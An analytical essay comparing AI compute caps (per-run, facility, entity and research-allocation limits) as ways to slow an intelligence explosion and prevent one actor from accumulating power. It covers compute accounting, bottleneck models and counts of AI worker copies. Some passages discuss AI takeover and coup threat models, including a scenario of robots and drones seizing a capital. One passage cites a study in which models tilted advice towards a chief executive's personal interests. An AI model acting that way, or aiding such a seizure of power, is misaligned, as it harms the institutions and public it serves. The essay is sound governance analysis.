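The group's November proposal sets this kind of ceiling. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) ask companies to account for their compute and then move it away from "capabilities R&D", meaning research and development that makes models stronger. The accounting has four steps.

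The company first logs every job on its chips, measured in GPU-hours. A longer version of the proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), lists what each entry should contain. All entries record the user, the type of chip and the time. Entries for research jobs also record the code and datasets, while those for inference record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. If an AI agent launches a research job, the entry identifies the agent, so an auditor can trace the work back to whatever started it.

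Next, the company converts the GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs. AI systems would do some of the classifying and people would do the rest. Chips that are switched off, newly installed or in reserve go into a separate category for idle compute.

The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of the projects it classified as non-capabilities work, for example 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project, but only a 26 percent chance if the proportion were a hundredth. The company would also have to describe the project honestly enough for a reader to recognize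 the problem.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to establish both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, one that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research could be using as much as 21 percent.

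Larsen and Dean want companies to first include these disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later publish them in financial reports or under a law with serious penalties. The disclosures alone would not limit anything. The cap comes from the second part of the proposal, which they illustrate with an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
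|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with data later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows count towards the cap, so the total falls from 66 to 20 percent. Even if it did no capabilities research, the company would fall short of the minimum shares proposed in August unless it reduced its idle compute or the law excluded idle chips from the calculation.

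The starting point is plausible for a leading developer. Non-capabilities work makes up about 6 percent of all research compute in the "before" column. Anthropic estimated that safety work took the same share of its own research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories may not match exactly. Anthropic published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements, but it did not commit to a maximum.

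### What counts as capabilities research

Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and using AI inside the company to help with any of these. Elsewhere they accept research with "minimal" effects on capabilities as non-capabilities work, so a trivial side effect would probably not put a project in the capabilities category. They say they have no precise definition, and think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot greatly improve capabilities through work outside the category.

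In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three conditions for a definition. Government restrictions on the activities it covers should slow AI progress, it should still work when companies relabel their projects, and reasonable experts should apply it in much the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can still use compute for safety research and for customers, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

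The most common difficulty is how to classify safety research that also improves models. Suppose a safety team trains a model to admit when it is unsure of an answer. The training makes the model less likely to mislead people, but also makes it a better research assistant. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the whole project counts as capabilities research and competes for the same 15 or 20 percent as attempts to build a stronger model. A company that cared little about safety might cut the project first. The August proposal would let the company count the project as safety work if it published the method. Westover and Sheffield exempt some "narrow safety activities", but suggest dropping the exemption if it proves too hard to apply, which would put all of a company's safety research under the cap.

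Internal coding agents are harder to classify because one agent can do many kinds of work. Their compute is logged as internal inference, and whether it counts depends on the task. If an agent spends the morning speeding up the company's training software and the afternoon fixing its payroll system, only the morning's compute counts. The log helps if the agent launches a research job, but if it only suggests an idea to an engineer, an auditor may need to read the transcript.

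An agent might also use only a few GPU-hours to find an improvement that saves millions of GPU-hours in later training runs. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which keeps the accounting manageable but leaves out small jobs with valuable results. Later experiments to test the improvement would probably use more compute and would count towards the cap.

When a programmer asks a chatbot to fix some code, the compute that produces the answer initially counts as serving a customer. If the company later trains on the conversation, or on a paraphrase of it, that compute counts towards the cap. In the "after" column, training on half of all customer conversations would raise the capabilities total to about 45 percent, so a company near the limit would have a strong reason to train on only a small selection of them. Because a company might decide to train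 on a conversation months after publishing its figures, the rules would need to say whether it must correct the old disclosure or count the compute in the current one.

Reinforcement learning is easier to classify under this ceiling than under a limit on network links. The logs would show that a model's practice attempts are used in training, so those attempts would count as capabilities research.

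### A delay of about a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. The estimate assumes that the cap starts about six weeks after they published the proposal, that the leading companies comply, and that the cap's definition covers the research that matters. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

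A delay is also meaningful only relative to a forecast of what would happen without the cap, and those forecasts vary widely. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate AI research by 2028, while a simple model by METR, which evaluates AI systems, predicts that more than 99 percent of the tasks involved will be automated in 2032. IFP adds that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress.

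The growth of companies' compute gives a rough check on the figure. If a cap cuts the research share from a to b and total compute grows g-fold a year, the amount of research compute returns to its old level after

t = ln(a/b) / ln(g)

years. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth in spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If compute grows as fast as spending, a company that goes from 66 to 15 percent needs about 13 months at Anthropic's rate, or 16 at OpenAI's, to get back to where it started. After that, its research compute continues to grow but remains 13 or 16 months behind where it would have been. This is close to Larsen and Dean's year, although it measures only a delay in compute. How far such a delay would slow AI-driven research is a separate question.

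Other methods of pacing would gain less time, according to the same group's modelling. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Postponing a single pre-training run by six weeks while research continued would gain only two or three days.

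Lifland attributes the last result to researchers continuing to find better methods while they wait. These methods build up into a "software overhang", which could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumes, and other developers could steal them in the meantime. A cap on research compute is meant to slow both the discovery and the use of such methods, but *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates it as only similar to or slightly better than a waiting period. Politics aside, the paper favors combining the two, because the cap would slow progress immediately and the waiting period would have more lasting effects.

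Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as the MIRI draft treaty. Under IFP's approach, companies would have incentives to shift compute and staff towards customers, new applications and safety only after their automated research passed a threshold for severe risk. That would cost less if the danger never appeared, but it relies on someone measuring the danger in time.

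### Growth within the cap

A company can obey an allocation cap and still grow as fast as it can buy or rent chips. Suppose a 15 percent cap takes effect when a company has a million H100-equivalents, and its total compute triples every year, in line with the growth in OpenAI's spending.

| Years from now | Total | Allowed for capabilities research | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 150,000 | 850,000 |
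| 1 | 3 million | 450,000 | 2.55 million |
| 2 | 9 million | 1.35 million | 7.65 million |

If the company used 66 percent of its compute for capabilities research before the cap, that was 660,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later it could legally use twice as many. The compute left for everything else would have grown more than twentyfold, from 340,000 H100-equivalents to 7.65 million.

Much of that compute would go to customers, which would spread power in some ways and concentrate it in others. Westover and Sheffield argue that outside access spreads both power and information about what models can do. IFP warns that a leading company could gain a large advantage if its internal models became much stronger than the ones it sold. A shift towards customers might narrow that gap. But the company would still own or control the models and could raise prices or cut off a customer. It would also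 collect more revenue, which it could spend on more chips.

The cap also does not limit how a company uses its models for its own benefit, as long as the work doesn't improve AI. Larsen and Dean divide internal inference into "capabilities" and "safety", and count anything without significant effects on capabilities as safety. On a literal reading, that would include the compute a company used to run a million copies of its best model to plan takeovers of rivals or lobby governments.

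Because the limit is a percentage, companies with more compute can do more capabilities research. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with four million H100-equivalents could use 600,000 for this research, more than a rival with 500,000 has in total.

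## Which caps stop a catastrophic training run

A developer can build the same dangerous model in four ways. It can train a very large model from scratch, reach the same ability with a smaller run and better algorithms, or train an existing model further. It can also have AI systems work out how to build the model, through many experiments and a great deal of inference, and then train it.

The table compares the caps assuming developers comply. The run and facility caps come from the proposals described earlier. The entity cap is 500,000 H100s, and the allocation cap is the proposed 15 percent limit on research into stronger models.

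| Route | Run cap | Facility cap | Entity cap | Allocation cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large run | Stops it | Delays it by months or years | Delays it by weeks | Delays it by months |
| A smaller run with better algorithms | Stops it until methods outpace the cap | Little effect | Little effect | Slows the search for methods, but not their spread |
| Further training of an existing model | Stops it only with a strict limit on post-training | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces the number of attempts |
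| Automated research | Misses most of the work | Little effect | Slows it if compute is a bottleneck | Slows it if compute is a bottleneck |

### One very large run

A cap on individual training runs is best suited to stopping a catastrophic one. If the danger begins at 10^27 FLOP and the cap is 10^26, a developer that complies never reaches that danger level. But nobody knows where the danger begins, and the proposed caps differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would have been legal under the two caps at 10^27 FLOP and far over the other two.

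The other caps only affect how long such a run takes. A run of 10^27 operations would take 17 days at 40 percent utilization with all the compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Under an entity cap of 500,000 H100s, it would take 58 days. If OpenAI kept its chips but could use only 15 percent of them, it would take 112 days, which is still within the usual length of a leading run. An entity cap would have to be below about 80,000 H100s, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's estimated total, to make the run last more than a year.

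A facility cap does more to stop a catastrophic run if the developer trains at one site. The same run would take about nine and a half months under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s and nearly eight years under a cap of 10^19. Few companies would start an eight-year run, so the lower cap comes close to a ban. But a developer that can link several sites avoids most of the delay.

### A smaller run with better algorithms

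Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute each year, so a fixed cap on training runs is effective only for a while. It would stay effective for longer if limited access to compute also slowed the discovery of better algorithms. Barnett tested whether it would by looking at how much compute past discoveries took.

The study covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from the two models' predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train all the models in that paper, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The examples below give that speed as an equivalent number of H100s.

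| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's training state over many chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 51 |
| PTD-P (combines three ways of dividing up training) | 2021 | Negligible | 485 |
| FlashAttention (speeds up a central step of the transformer) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| FP8-LM (trains in 8-bit arithmetic) | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
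| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not reported |

Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check the result, although they often needed many chips for a short speed test.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with a budget equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. About half would also have been possible with hardware no faster than 8 H100s. In Barnett's data, exactly half of the innovations took less than 10^21 operations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

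Both are budgets or hardware limits for a whole actor, so they are much stricter than a run cap. Barnett also adds together all the models in a paper, whereas a run cap would count each one separately. The most compute-intensive of the 36 innovations took 3.9 × 10^23 operations, so even the 10^24 cap in the MIRI draft would have permitted every one of them. The largest set of hardware, 485 H100s, is about a twentieth of what the lower FLOP/s limit on a facility would allow. The proposed caps would therefore have left all of this research legal, and the draft would have to rely on its ban on research and its list of approved techniques for larger runs to restrict it.

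Several limitations suggest that the innovations took more compute than Barnett counted. Researchers rarely report failed experiments. The study also leaves out later tests at larger scale and the earlier work each paper built on. It covers only innovations used in open models, so it misses any that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and it omits post-training. Barnett notes that post-training has usually taken less compute than pre-training, but that this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

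The hardware result uses less data than the operations result because the papers give enough detail for a hardware estimate in only 23 of the 36 cases. Ten of the 13 missing cases took more than 10^22 operations, so the share that fit on 8 H100s may be too high. But a hardware cap would have only delayed some of this work, because a small cluster can run for longer. At 40 percent utilization, 8 H100s complete 10^23 operations in about a year.

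Other considerations make caps look more effective in the study than they would be in practice. The researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could use smaller models, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for innovations that take little compute to test.

Barnett finds that the total operations used to develop a new method rise about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware used rises 2.1-fold, excluding innovations that took negligible operations. Computing per dollar rises only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the increase. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used for the leading models of 2025. However, the trend doesn't show that new ideas need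 this much compute, since researchers may be using the compute they have.

A run cap therefore works against this route as long as regulators keep lowering it ahead of new methods. Facility and entity caps of the proposed size restrict neither the research nor the smaller final run. An allocation cap would reduce research at the companies it covers, but once a method is public, any developer can use it.

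### Further training of an existing model

A developer that starts from an existing model doesn't have to repeat its pre-training. Anyone can already download capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B.

The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero took about 6 × 10^23 operations. This kind of training uses chips inefficiently because much of it consists of generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume it runs at no more than about 20 percent of peak speed. At 10 percent, 1,000 H100s could repeat this reinforcement learning in 70 days. That many chips would be a tenth of the lower FLOP/s limit on a facility and 0.2 percent of an entity cap of 500,000.

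A run cap does no better even if the law counts the base model's training together with the reinforcement learning. The total is less than 4 × 10^24 operations, which is legal under three of the four proposals. The MIRI draft would prohibit the reinforcement learning because it has a separate, much lower limit for post-training. The draft would also make the training hard to do in secret, because sixteen H100s, the most it allows outside monitored sites, would need 12 years to finish the reinforcement learning at the same 10 percent utilization, and two years just to reach the post-training limit.

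This route may come to require more compute. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of a leading model's total. Additions that large would use up much of an ordinary run cap, though smaller ones would still fit within it.

An allocation cap would include all of this work, since post-training makes a model stronger. But a cap of 15 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 260,000 H100-equivalents. A limit of that size makes a company choose among projects, but it would not prevent a project that needs 1,000 chips.

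### How much research a run cap misses

When AI systems do the research, compute is used to train models, run experiments and run the AI researchers themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that people usually mean training compute when they talk about compute and AI progress, and builds its model on the compute that runs the AI researchers. A run cap applies to each training run, including experimental ones, but it limits neither the number of experiments nor the amount of inference.

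The best public evidence on the size of the gap comes from Denain and Wu, who estimate that final runs took about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI reached that total by adding the $3 billion listed for training in documents for investors to its own estimate of $2 billion for research. The figures are rough, partly because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of the year.

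The remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At $2 per H100-hour, that money would buy 2.25 billion chip-hours, which is 1.2 × 10^27 operations at 15 percent utilization and 3.2 × 10^27 at 40 percent. OpenAI therefore probably used more operations outside its final runs in one year than the highest proposed cap allows for a single run, even though every experiment could have complied with that cap.

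The compute used in final training runs can fall while the total used in development rises. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. A regulator who measured only final runs would have seen a decline. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

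The compute used to run AI researchers doesn't count toward a training total either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model writes on a research task that takes up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that future AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's.

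An entity cap limits both the number of AI researchers a company can run and the experiments they can do. A cap of 500,000 H100s would have cut OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 by 71 percent. If the cut fell evenly on both, the central estimate would drop from 20 million AI researchers to about 6 million, still far more than the thousands of people that leading companies employ. Whether the cap would matter therefore depends on whether that many AI researchers can make progress with few experiments.

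### Would a shortage of compute slow automated research?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls compute one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself on existing hardware. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so beyond some point extra researchers may have nothing to run their experiments on. If the objection is right, caps on an organization's compute would also limit this kind of self-improvement.

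Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn the objection into a formula for the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labor by people or AI, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. F combines compute and labor into one measure of research effort. Its form depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

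If σ is above 1, more labor can make up for a lack of compute, for example through better-designed experiments. Explosive growth then requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which earlier researchers consider possible. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if φ alone exceeds 1. With φ above 1, even a fixed team of human researchers would make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

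To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted between staff and compute as wages and chip prices changed from 2014 to 2024. The estimate was 2.58, which means labor replaces compute easily. They then repeated the estimate, measuring research compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The result was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means labor can hardly replace such experiments.

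The same data thus support opposite conclusions. The data are also poor, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

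Even if compute is a real bottleneck, research effort could still jump sharply. If compute and labor start with equal weight in the formula for F, unlimited labor can multiply research effort by at most 2 when σ is 0.5 and by at most 32 when σ is 0.83. Both values rule out endless acceleration, but a 32-fold increase would still be an enormous change for a regulator to deal with.

#### The case that experiments are a bottleneck

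Methods that work on small models may not work on large ones. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, considers this a crux of the debate. If the most important improvements show up only at large scale, AI researchers will need large experiments to find them.

Some evidence points that way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that progress in pre-training algorithms has been worth about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

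C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. With T fixed at 10, doubling A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more, because the developer lacks the compute to exploit it. In such a world a run cap would also limit what automated research could achieve.

Another explanation for the difference is that developers had growing amounts of compute, so they looked for methods that suited large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a long shortage of compute might look for methods that suit small runs. The past trend is therefore an uncertain guide to what would happen under a cap.

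AI agents doing research may also run out of easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more. This is evidence against large gains from inference alone, although newer models may do better.

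#### The case that algorithms can advance without more chips

Barnett's data support this side, since so many important methods took little compute to develop. Chan and colleagues list ways for AI researchers to get around a compute shortage. They could get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, run experiments with less compute, choose approaches that rely less on compute, or find improvements that need no experiments.

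Chan and colleagues also report estimates of r, the returns to research effort. When AI does all the research and r is above 1, progress accelerates because growth in the AI workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times its initial speed.

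This calculation leaves out compute bottlenecks, so it can't show that they are unimportant. The plausible range for r extends below 1 in two of the three areas. The estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues say r would be lower if compute stopped growing, and describe the evidence on bottlenecks as mixed.

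Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after Claude models had gained 16 points. Even if that report is accurate, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain is only 9 percent per point. The effect of each point was probably still well below the threshold, but it seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

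#### What this means for the caps

A severe shortage of compute would probably slow automated research, since at least some experiments are hard to replace, but how much is unknown. That favors the entity and allocation caps over the others, because they limit the total compute available for experiments. The allocation cap is less disruptive because a company can keep serving customers with the rest of its chips. The estimate that a 15 percent limit would gain about a year depends on compute being a fairly strong bottleneck.

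A facility cap does little against this route. Experiments can run separately, so a company can spread them over many sites without fast links between the sites.

A run cap alone might even loosen the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the bottleneck depends on research compute divided by the size of the largest runs. The compute OpenAI used outside its final training runs in 2024 would have been enough for between 2 and 27 experiments the size of GPT-4.5. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same compute would be enough for more than a thousand experiments at the cap. AI researchers could test every promising idea at the largest size allowed, and the methods they found would be well suited to runs just below the cap. A government that wanted to cap runs for many years would therefore have good reason to limit research compute too.

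### A small developer with a large allowance

Limits on organizations constrain small developers least. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in 12 months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 8,000 chips for the full year, or 1.6 percent of a cap of 500,000 chips per organization. A small company can also save on research by learning from the leading developers. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

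Consider an imaginary company a quarter of that size, with 2,000 H100s. It has no prospect of dominating anyone, but it has a good dataset and copies its methods from published work. In four months at 40 percent utilization, it can complete one run of 8 × 10^24 operations. If methods have improved enough for a run of that size to produce a dangerous model, the company can train it with 0.4 percent of its allowance under the entity cap. A facility cap of 10^19 FLOP/s would let it add another 8,000 chips.

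A 15 percent allocation cap would be more of an obstacle, if it applied to companies this small. The company could use only 300 of its chips for the run, which would then take more than two years. But it could get around the limit by renting another 11,300 chips and leaving them idle, unless the law excluded idle chips from the total. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $65 million over the four months.

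A run cap of 10^24 would stop the company after 15 days, while caps of 10^25 and 10^27 would let it finish.

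## Which caps stop one actor from accumulating power

The imaginary company with 2,000 H100s could put everyone at risk without gaining much power over anyone. An organization that wanted power would need a large amount of AI labor under its own control. The argument for capping its total compute runs as follows:

1. More compute lets an organization run more AI workers, or faster ones.
2. AI workers can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler or executive now needs.
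3. An organization with a large enough lead in AI labor can escape the control of competitors, courts and voters.
4. Governments should therefore limit how much compute any one organization holds.

In their 2025 study of coups for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar support the first three steps but don't take the fourth. They recommend rules on how people may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties and wide access to the best models. They also warn that sharing a model may not be enough if one actor holds most of the compute needed to get the best results from it. A limit on compute holdings could help with that.

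### How many copies a stock of chips can run

DeepSeek-R1 is no longer among the strongest models, but several companies have published how fast it runs. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) reported a test of the model on 68 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The system processed 16,384 queries at once and produced 6,496 tokens a second per chip. If each query counts as one copy of the model, each chip ran about 241 copies, and each copy wrote about 27 tokens a second.

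Now take an organization at the entity cap used earlier, 500,000 H100-equivalents. A GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the organization could hold 200,000 of them:

200,000 chips × 241 copies per chip ≈ 48 million copies

This assumes that every chip runs the model at the speed of the test and never waits for work. The speed is not unusual. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that R1 produced about 5,400 tokens a second per chip on the newer GB300 under server conditions, and NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists a result of about 9,400. The size of the model matters more. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so a model that used 300 billion would need eight times as much computation, which would cut the number of copies to about 6 million.

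One copy of a model does not necessarily do the work of one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into human workdays in two ways. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Each copy of R1 works about three times that fast. The second is based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that METR had timed people doing, and gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday. The 200,000 chips would produce about 112 trillion tokens a day.

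Forethought instead divides a project's computing speed by that of a human brain, which it puts at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. For a project with 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, that gives between a million and 10 billion AI copies. The same calculation gives a far lower range for the cap of 500,000.

| Method | Result for 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous queries | 48 million copies |
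| Tokens, at the speed of human thought | 470 million workdays every day |
| Tokens, at GPT-5's rate on software tasks | 14 to 140 million workdays every day |
| Computing speed of the brain | 5,000 to 50 million copies |

Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million workers for the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to run models in 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Twice as many chips run about twice as many copies, so the first premise is right about the direction, but nobody yet knows how many workers a given cap would allow.

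An organization can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. If the forecast is right, an entity cap could remove nine-tenths of the company's compute and still leave enough to run all the copies.

### Why the other caps leave the number open

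A cap on training runs lets an actor run any number of copies of a model, because running a copy adds nothing to the model's training compute. Existing legal thresholds have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI while it is running, finds that every existing regime sets its threshold by training compute and none imposes duties on inference.

Under a facility cap, a site of 10^19 FLOP/s could run about 970,000 copies of R1, but the owner could add more sites. Copies that work on separate tasks don't need fast links to one another, so the owner would lose little by spreading them across sites.

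The table applies each cap to a company with OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents and shows what happens if the company triples its compute.

| Cap | Copies now | Copies after tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Run cap, at any level | 168 million | 503 million |
| Facility cap of 10^19 FLOP/s | 168 million, at 172 sites | 503 million, at 516 sites |
| Allocation cap of 15 percent | 168 million, of which 25 million may do research into stronger models | 503 million, of which 75 million may |
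| Entity cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents | 48 million | 48 million |

Only the entity cap keeps the number of model copies a company can run from growing as it buys more compute. Even under that cap, the number would rise as developers found ways to run more copies on each chip. If copies per chip tripled every year, 48 million copies would become more than 400 million in two years.

### Replacing people who can refuse

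According to Forethought, even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. Large projects also depend on many people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Someone with tens of millions of capable and obedient AI workers wouldn't have to persuade any of these groups.

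Stead and Hobbs call the resulting loss of influence "human redundancy" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. People now have a say partly because others need their labor, purchases, military service and cooperation in government. A general strike, for example, would achieve little in a country where AI systems did most of the work.

This premise depends on what the copies can do, because more chips don't help with a task the model can't perform at all. Epoch AI stressed in 2025 that its 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million people in their jobs, because people could still do many things that AI systems could not. AI systems can do more tasks now, but the same limit applies to those they still can't do.

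Physical work also limits what an actor can do with compute, because chips alone can't replace soldiers and factory workers. The actor would also need robots or weapons that run without people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and might cost less than $1 an hour after mass production. It also argues that a plotter wouldn't need to replace a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

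*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in 5,757 trials, in which each model recommended investments for a fictional company. The models tilted their advice towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. Recommending investments is far less serious than helping with a coup, and a model that favors its boss in small matters might still refuse a plainly illegal order. But the result suggests that developers can't assume an AI employee will serve the institution over the person in charge.

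An entity cap reduces the number of AI workers but doesn't affect whether they would refuse to help with a coup. That depends mainly on how developers train them and who can retrain them. Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and reject requests for help with a coup, with security strict enough to stop even senior executives from removing those safeguards. If these measures worked, 48 million copies would be less dangerous than a few thousand that obeyed one person without question.

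### When a lead becomes hard to challenge

A lead in compute can compound. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of data centers. If AI also automates AI research, the leader may improve its models faster than its rivals can copy them.

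In the more extreme versions of this premise, an organization outgrows the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours. A company with a monopoly on very advanced AI might earn trillions of dollars a year. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Elections might also come too rarely to influence events that unfold within months.

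Courts could be too slow as well. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own staff and builds many factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of small armed drones and takes over the capital.

But a lead alone does not put anyone beyond control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. A company's data centers need electricity, replacement chips and local police protection, and a government that noticed the danger early could withhold any of them. In Forethought's scenario, the government acts only after the company has its factories, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI progresses and how much outsiders can see.

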